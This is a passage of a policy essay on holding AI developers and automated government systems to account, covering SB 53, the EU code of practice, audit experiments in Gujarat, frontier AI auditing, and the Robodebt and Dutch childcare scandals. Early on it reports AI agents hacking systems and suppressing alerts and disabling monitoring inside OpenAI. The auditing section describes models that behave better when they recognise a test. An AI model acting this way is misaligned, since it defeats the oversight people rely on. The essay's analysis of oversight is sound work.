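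The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. Boone doesn't mention SB 53. That law did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. One likely reason the hack wasn't covered is that the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

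OpenAI's own publications became useful once they reached Bonta, who has the power to go to court and has used them to support his case. He cites the company's October disclosure that AI agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises, which he couldn't do if it had never made any.

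But a company can also offer publications in place of answers. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, most of what the attorney general received was already public. A coalition of attorneys general has also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

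OpenAI says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. It also argues that he has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Whatever the result, other developers may be less willing to report voluntarily because Bonta quoted a company's candid disclosures against it. This is one argument for making such disclosures compulsory.

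### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU also lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but it gives a regulator more power over the contents. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

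The code requires signatories to consider the same four dangers as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and to define levels of risk for them. Signatories must send their frameworks, and a safety report on each model, to the European Commission's AI Office.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework? | The company | The company, following the code's requirements if it has signed |
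| Who can read it? | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Can a regulator object that it is too weak? | Mainly if it leaves out a required subject | Yes, if it does not meet the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks |
| What can a regulator do? | Sue for a civil penalty | Demand information, test the model, require changes and restrict or withdraw the model |
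| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them. Its disputes with online platforms suggest that a serious case could take years.

The EU's approach also makes it harder for outsiders to help find breaches. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises because the framework and the system cards were public, although it had no power to act on what it found. The Commission can act on a breach in the EU, but a watchdog may never see the full safety report that would reveal one. Publishing more of these reports would let outsiders look for problems the AI Office had missed, although companies would have to remove details that could help attackers.

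Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign, so this doesn't show that the code made them more open. The Commission also had no power to enforce the rules when the researchers scored the companies.

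### What does a promise bind if its author can rewrite it?

A company that keeps the right to change its published safety policy can remove the commitments in it, as Anthropic did. In 2023 the company promised to pause the training or release of its models if their abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

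This is a serious argument, and a company that believes a promise has become harmful shouldn't have to keep it forever. But a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing difficult, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing its promise. Anyone who had relied on the promise for protection against a race between developers lost that protection as the race intensified.

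SB 53 doesn't prevent this kind of change. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and wait until 31 March to tell the public. A court might hold that the old rule applied until the company published the new one, but the public would still learn of the change after the release.

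The promise still has some force. While a rule is in place, the company can't legally break it or mislead people about whether it has complied. If the company wants to drop the rule, it has to do so openly, and employees, customers and journalists can ask why. An employee who knows that managers ignored the rule can report them with legal protection. All this constrains a company that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

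Penalties for broken promises can also encourage companies to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to running ten specific tests before every release, and another commits to "appropriate testing". If both run the same nine tests, the first has broken its commitment and the second probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to make its commitment as vague as the second's.

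A law could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum list of tests that no company can drop. It could also require companies to announce any weaker rule well before releasing a model under it, which would give regulators and the public time to object. In the EU, the Commission can already challenge a weakened framework that no longer meets the Act's requirements, even if the company has followed the framework exactly.

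## Under what conditions do audits change what the audited party does?

Many people want outside auditors to check frontier AI developers, partly because a company can rewrite its own safety framework. It is hard to tell from AI alone whether audits change what companies do, because an audited company often faces lawsuits and bad publicity at the same time. The best evidence comes from pollution control, where researchers have tested audits and inspections in randomised experiments.

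### Auditors the factory didn't choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme's formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificate from the regulator every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

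Few people trusted the audit results. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought they were inaccurate, and the factories went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did nothing with them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

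Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen half of the factories followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements.
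- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

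The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, a modest drop that came mainly from water pollution. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened a factory with closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

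The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it separately. A few extremely dirty factories account for part of the fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who checked them.

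### The price of an auditor's silence

Some invented figures show why the new rules may work better together. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in an AI developer's model. If the auditor reports it, there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire someone else next year, costing the auditor $1 million in profit. If the auditor hides it, there is a 2% chance that someone will find out and the auditor will lose its licence, which is worth $10 million. The expected costs are:

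Reporting the fault: 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

Hiding the fault: 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000

An auditor who cares only about money would hide the fault. If a regulator assigns the auditor instead, the auditor no longer loses a client by reporting honestly, but the developer could still buy its silence for a little over $200,000. If the regulator also has a second team repeat one audit in five, and that team always finds the fault, hiding it would have an expected cost of at least 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million. A bribe would have to be larger than that.

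The threat depends on the licence as well as the repeat audits, because an auditor with no licence or reputation to lose could ignore repeat audits. Gujarat's auditors had certificates under the old rules, but hardly anyone checked their work.

### More inspections, few costly penalties

In another study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of official inspections at a group of Gujarat factories and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The factories' compliance improved only slightly.

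In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these factories were more than twice as likely as others to be formally cited for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and a citation alone gave a factory little reason to install expensive equipment.

The random choice of factories also weakened the inspections. Duflo and colleagues found that when the regulator chose for itself, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest up to ten times. They estimated that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment therefore shows that a regulator can find many more faults without changing much if it rarely punishes faults of that kind, not that inspections are useless. In the earlier calculation of a victim's chance of a remedy,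 better detection also helped little when the forum seldom acted.

### What would carry over to AI?

The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Pollution has legal limits and standard measuring equipment, so a second reading can expose a false one. AI auditors often have no such limits to check against. New York's law sets no pass mark for hiring software, and the EU's online platforms supply many of the criteria that auditors apply to them. If two honest auditors can disagree about whether a chatbot's safeguards are adequate, a conflicting second opinion doesn't prove that the first auditor lied.

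| In Gujarat | A possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A regulator assigns auditors from an approved list | There may be only a few qualified firms |
| A fixed fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a fund that pays auditors | The work varies greatly between systems |
| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats some of the tests | The developer has to preserve the version the first team tested |
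| A bonus for accuracy | Higher pay for results that a second team confirms | Many judgements have no agreed correct answer |
| Threats of closure and loss of power | Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a system | The regulator needs both the legal power and the will to use it |

An AI model is easier to check than a factory because a second auditor can run the same tests on an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. Choosing auditors independently is harder for AI, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work.

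As far as the Gujarat researchers knew, audited companies hired their auditors directly in every market. The EU kept this arrangement for online platforms, and X was able to replace the auditor that had criticised it. The Gujarat results show that certificates and limits on repeat business may not be enough to keep auditors honest. They don't prove that platforms' auditors file false reports, since large accounting firms have reputations to protect.

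### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

An audit can change a product even when the auditor has no official power. In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified photographed faces as male or female. Their audit, Gender Shades, found that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies a version of their paper without company names in December 2017, and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

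Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, repeated the tests in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then, the three companies in the original audit had all released new versions of their software, IBM 66 days after receiving the paper and the others after about six months. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

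| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 percentage points | 16.7 percentage points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies improved greatly, and two of them ended far ahead of the unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. But this was an observational study of five companies, which the researchers had not chosen at random. The named companies may already have been working on new versions. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Buolamwini was also evaluating the effect of an audit she had led. Still, IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably contributed.

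The improvement was also narrow. A US government study published in 2019 tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM tried to fix its data by building a new collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, but it did not ask the people in them.

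The companies had unusually good reasons to act. The fault was easy to measure, and better training data could reduce it without making the product less profitable. Naming several companies together also let customers compare them. An audit of a platform's recommendations gives the platform less reason to act, because a safer feed might reduce the time people spend there and users can't easily compare it with a competitor's.

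In 2024 Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined a much wider range of AI audits, including those by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and campaign groups. They found that only some of the audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and linked success to an audit's methods, its design and the institutions around it. A law firm, for instance, can use a finding in a lawsuit, while an academic may have no plan beyond publishing it. A review like this can't fully separate the effect of an audit from that of public pressure that was already building. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI, which widened its internal monitoring in 2026 after outsiders had tested it.

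### Three proposals for overseeing AI auditors

In 2022 Raji and the legal scholars Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that requiring AI audits would achieve little unless governments also built institutions to support independent auditors. They proposed a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide what to investigate, and an oversight board to approve auditors and help them get access. The board would particularly help outsiders like Buolamwini and Gebru, who could study the face software only because the companies sold public access to it. A company that uses hiring software internally can refuse to let researchers test it.

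In 2024, David Manheim and colleagues argued that publishing more AI auditing standards could make matters worse, because the standards would conflict and soon become outdated. They wanted a permanent audit standards board to update the criteria and methods, and wanted audits to cover the whole development process as well as the finished system. Such a board could have told the EU's auditors how to judge systemic risks. But people from the companies and audit firms would probably have much of the expertise it needed, so it could also turn their existing habits into official criteria.

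The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and an insurer of AI systems that could benefit if audits become common.

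*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and more than 30 other specialists, proposes that auditors use confidential company information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the organisation as well as its models, including AI that it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how its managers make safety decisions. An auditor who tested only released models would miss a dangerous system that the company kept for its own researchers.

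*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels and recommends Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally. Level 1 is a time-limited audit with restricted access, similar to the outside testing that some developers already allow (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). At Level 4, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that could withstand deliberate deception. This level is meant to be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

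Deception is a serious problem for any audit that a company can prepare for. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed it in a Lawfare interview as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected official tests and reduced their emissions only during them. Factories in Gujarat knew when auditors would visit, so they too could run their pollution controls for the visit. An AI developer could give auditors a safer version of its model, and a model might itself behave better when it recognises a test. Unannounced checks on the system that customers use would help with both problems.

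AVERI's levels describe how much confidence an audit provides, not what happens after it. Even a Level 4 audit would need a regulator, an insurer or large customers to act on its findings before it changed what the audited party does.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A dispute in the United States in October 2026 showed how much an audit's effect depends on who approves the auditors and who can act on their findings. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had published a policy framework in June that asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks.

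That month, members of the House of Representatives circulated a draft law, the Great American AI Act. It would have required a federal official to license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million a day (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

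On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft required outside evaluations, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and an imminent risk would have to be reported within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

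#### Would licensing keep evaluators honest?

The draft bill set no standards for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

The evidence from Gujarat supports this prediction. Auditors there competed on price and could win business by being lenient. A ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove this incentive, because an evaluator could still hope that a favourable report would bring more work the next year.

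But Gujarat's auditors also had official certificates, so a licence alone would not solve the problem. A licensing body would need to repeat some evaluations and withdraw licences from firms that did poor work. Licensing can also keep out good evaluators, especially small non-profit groups that can't afford a long application. A regulator could reduce this risk by judging evaluators mainly on their results rather than their size or formal qualifications.

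#### Who could block a model?

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

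The court would also have to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim argues that the draft could have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it was under existing law, partly because it would also have prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

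Involving a court makes sense because a government could use the power to block models to punish a company it disliked, and a mistaken order could deprive many people of a useful product. Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote the draft with this danger in mind after conflicts with the executive branch. But a court has to be able to act in time. If an evaluator found that a model's safeguards failed in a third of tests but couldn't point to an imminent attack, the finding would probably not be enough to block the model under the draft, even if the developer refused to fix the safeguards. A short suspension while a judge considers the evidence would limit the government's power without requiring it to wait for an emergency.

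The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53. It would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim says the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and AI that automates AI research.

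An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the section on state laws. In December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that this section had been too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He also promised to support compulsory audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states.

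These commitments would address several of the criticisms if they became law. Giving evaluators the same access as employees would let them find problems that don't appear in the documents a company chooses to share. But Amodei's list, as reported, doesn't specify who would choose the evaluators or check their work. The Gujarat results suggest that these arrangements could determine whether evaluators report what they find.

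### Cost, secrecy, security and scarce experts

Companies object that rigorous audits are expensive. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new rules in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, although they call these figures tentative and left out some of the factories' costs. An audit of a frontier developer would cost far more, but so could a failure. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on a $5 million audit. The same audit could bankrupt a small firm that makes hiring software, so a law should scale the audit to the possible harm. For example, a small vendor could pay for one thorough test of its software, and each employer could then check its own pass rates.

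Trade secrets are a reason to limit what auditors publish, but not what they can see. Financial auditors routinely read confidential contracts and accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that companies have good reasons to keep many details of safety and security private, and that outsiders often need expert help to interpret them. A regulator could receive the full report while the public gets the scope, the criteria and the main findings. That would prevent a company from publicising favourable conclusions while restricting access to the rest, as HireVue did.

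The security objection is harder to answer, because anyone with access to a model's internal data, or to a list of its weaknesses, could leak it. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's computers and taking no copies. The company can also record what they open, provided it can't use those records to anticipate their findings. Some risk remains, but the company already accepts a similar risk with its own engineers, and an auditor may find security weaknesses that the engineers missed.

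Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to sympathise with it. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment gives some reason for optimism, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly when the factory didn't control their pay. Rotating evaluators every few years and having another team repeat part of their work could also help.

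The shortage of qualified people may be the most serious practical limit on AI audits. Auditors need technical skill, knowledge of how organisations fail and enough independence to deliver bad news, and frontier developers can offer many of these people much higher salaries. A law that suddenly required thousands of thorough audits would probably produce many superficial ones. Governments could train more auditors and require audits first for the systems that could do the most damage.

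Inspections in Gujarat did more good when the regulator chose the factories it suspected, but Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. This suggests that an AI regulator with few experts could direct most of its audits to where complaints, incidents or earlier findings indicate a problem, and choose the rest at random to find problems nobody has reported.

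## What does a remedy consist of, and who can order one?

An auditor who finds that a system is harming people can usually only report it. Someone else has to stop the harm and repair it, and doing so can involve five different remedies. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly tells a claimant to repay €3,000.

| Remedy | What the agency does | What an audit can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Sends no more automated demands | Evidence that the software is faulty |
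| Reversing the decision | Cancels the debt and refunds any repayments | A list of the people affected, if the agency kept logs |
| Compensating the person | Pays for the illness, lost home or other harm that the demand caused | Little, because losses differ from person to person |
| Correcting the system | Changes the calculation | The cause of the fault, and a repeat test after the repair |
| Preventing repetition | Changes the rules, staffing or checks that let the fault through | An examination of those checks |

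One remedy doesn't guarantee another. The agency could cancel this claimant's debt but keep sending false demands to other people, as an Australian department did for years.

To get any of these remedies, the claimant usually needs notice that software produced the demand, because someone who thinks an official checked the file may simply pay. The claimant also needs records of the data the software used and standing (the legal right to complain), and the complaint has to reach a body with power over the agency. Compensation also requires proof of loss, and a court that can award it may be unable to order changes to software that a vendor controls.

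An audit can provide some of the records, and it can identify victims who don't know that anything went wrong. But it can't give them standing or order the agency to do anything.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

In 2015 the Australian government began using software to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The law based each payment on a person's income in that fortnight. The software instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period of employment, which employers often gave as the whole year.

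In a hypothetical example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She reports everything correctly. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the software assigns her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. It therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed, and she receives a demand to repay benefits.

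Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand and asked employers for details. In September 2016 the Department of Human Services began sending 20,000 letters a week, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients had to disprove the figures themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Those who had moved and never saw the letter could have a debt raised against them automatically. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had reviewed.

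Robodebt was simple automation without machine learning, but it is relevant to AI because the lawyers, ombudsman, tribunal and courts that dealt with it would also deal with a government's AI systems. Their task was easier than it would be with AI, since anyone could check the arithmetic on paper. The faulty averaging still went uncorrected for four years, so a fault hidden in a trained model could last at least as long.

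### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful?

Officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began, and they received more while it was running.

| When | Warning or review | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
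| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups described false debts, and the press reported a suicide | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate | Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them | The department complied in those cases and continued averaging in others |
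| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful | Officials never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, reached a similar conclusion | The government gave up defending the method in court |

The Ombudsman's review did the most damage. Officials first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they supplied the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's office didn't seek outside legal advice and left its doubts out of the report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that this gave the scheme what the Royal Commission called "a veneer of legitimacy".

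Most of the harm came after the press had exposed the problem. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four-fifths came in the later period. Not every review produced a debt.

The tribunal had more power than the Ombudsman, but each of its decisions covered only one person. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so later claimants couldn't cite them. The department disagreed with the rulings but didn't appeal them. An appeal might have produced a ruling that the department couldn't ignore.

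Two recipients forced a change by taking the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government agreed to a settlement in which the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

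### What Robodebt's victims received

The scheme affected more than 440,000 people according to The Independent, or about 433,000 according to *Accountability and justice*. In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had paid and cancel what they still owed. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

Refunds reversed the decisions but did not compensate people for the distress those decisions had caused. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), a class action claimed that the government had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself. The first settlement paid A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the court did not have when it approved this settlement, and the claimants appealed.

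*Robodebt victims share in millions* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026 for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. This second payment was more than four times the first, so the investigation seems to have helped victims as well as informing the public.

The total cost of redress is often given as A$2.4 billion, but about A$1.76 billion of this consists of cancelled or refunded debts that the government should never have claimed.

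Most of the new compensation remains unpaid. Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, and anyone who hadn't registered by May 2026 is excluded. The government has promised to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without the income-test exemption, the payments could reduce people's benefits.

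Punishment has been much lighter. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) records that the anti-corruption commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because an investigation would not add value in the public interest. The anti-corruption commission later reversed this decision, and its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister.

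It didn't refer either official to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made during the investigation. Requiring the officials to answer questions had produced a fuller explanation but made them harder to punish.

To prevent a repeat, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell the public when they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted the government to consider a body with power to audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle. By 2026 it had changed how officials prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. These changes address the two deceptions that the anti-corruption body examined. But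 Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, had written in the preface to its report that whether the public service could prevent another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs, usually in advance. During the 2010s it treated many parents as fraudsters because of small errors or missing documents. A parent who received €15,000 in a year but couldn't prove they had paid their own €300 share might have to return the whole €15,000. Some parents lost their homes or jobs.

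AI played a larger part here than in Robodebt. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose applications for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But the model didn't set the size of the debts, and it didn't flag every victim. Investigators also suspected whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency. Correcting the model would have left the ruinous repayment rule in place.

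In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one such group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers didn't act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation, which the authority didn't pay at the time.

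In Australia, officials ignored tribunal members who had understood the law correctly. In the Netherlands, the parents' right to appeal was of little use because the highest administrative court accepted for years that the law required them to repay everything. The court changed its interpretation only in October 2019.

A lawyer for the parents, journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the issue. In November 2019 a government-appointed committee found institutional bias in the authority's work. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the outcome an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the next election.

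In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The tax authority paid the state with public money, so parents received nothing from the fine, and probably no official paid any of it personally. The Public Prosecution Service had already decided not to open a criminal investigation.

The compensation has been much more generous than in Australia. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each of them at least €30,000, which comes to more than €1.2 billion before any payment for additional losses. It also cancelled many of their debts.

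Some of the harm is much harder to repair. Authorities took more than 2,000 children of affected parents into care, but researchers haven't established how many of these removals the scandal caused. In a letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government describes measures for these young people and acknowledges that they suffered one government intervention on top of another.

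### Why are Dutch parents still waiting?

By 2026 the government had completed nearly all of its full assessments of parents' cases, according to its progress report for the first half of the year, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). The remaining work mostly concerns additional losses, such as damaged health. Parents can claim for these through the government website MijnHerstel, or tell their story to the foundation SGH, which then calculates the damage.

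Parents can get an offer through the website after about a month, while the foundation takes around three times as long, according to *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) in the newspaper Dagblad010. Four out of five parents have nevertheless chosen the foundation. They may expect more money or more help with their claim, but their choice also suggests that many want someone to listen to them. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cite a press report that parents wait 180 days before the foundation starts on their claims.

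In September the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month. It needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. That rate implies roughly 10,000 claims over 15 months, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month.

Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the junior minister responsible for the compensation. She has set up a task force to speed up the work, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government expects to miss the target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Parents are also claiming penalty payments from the government for missed deadlines.

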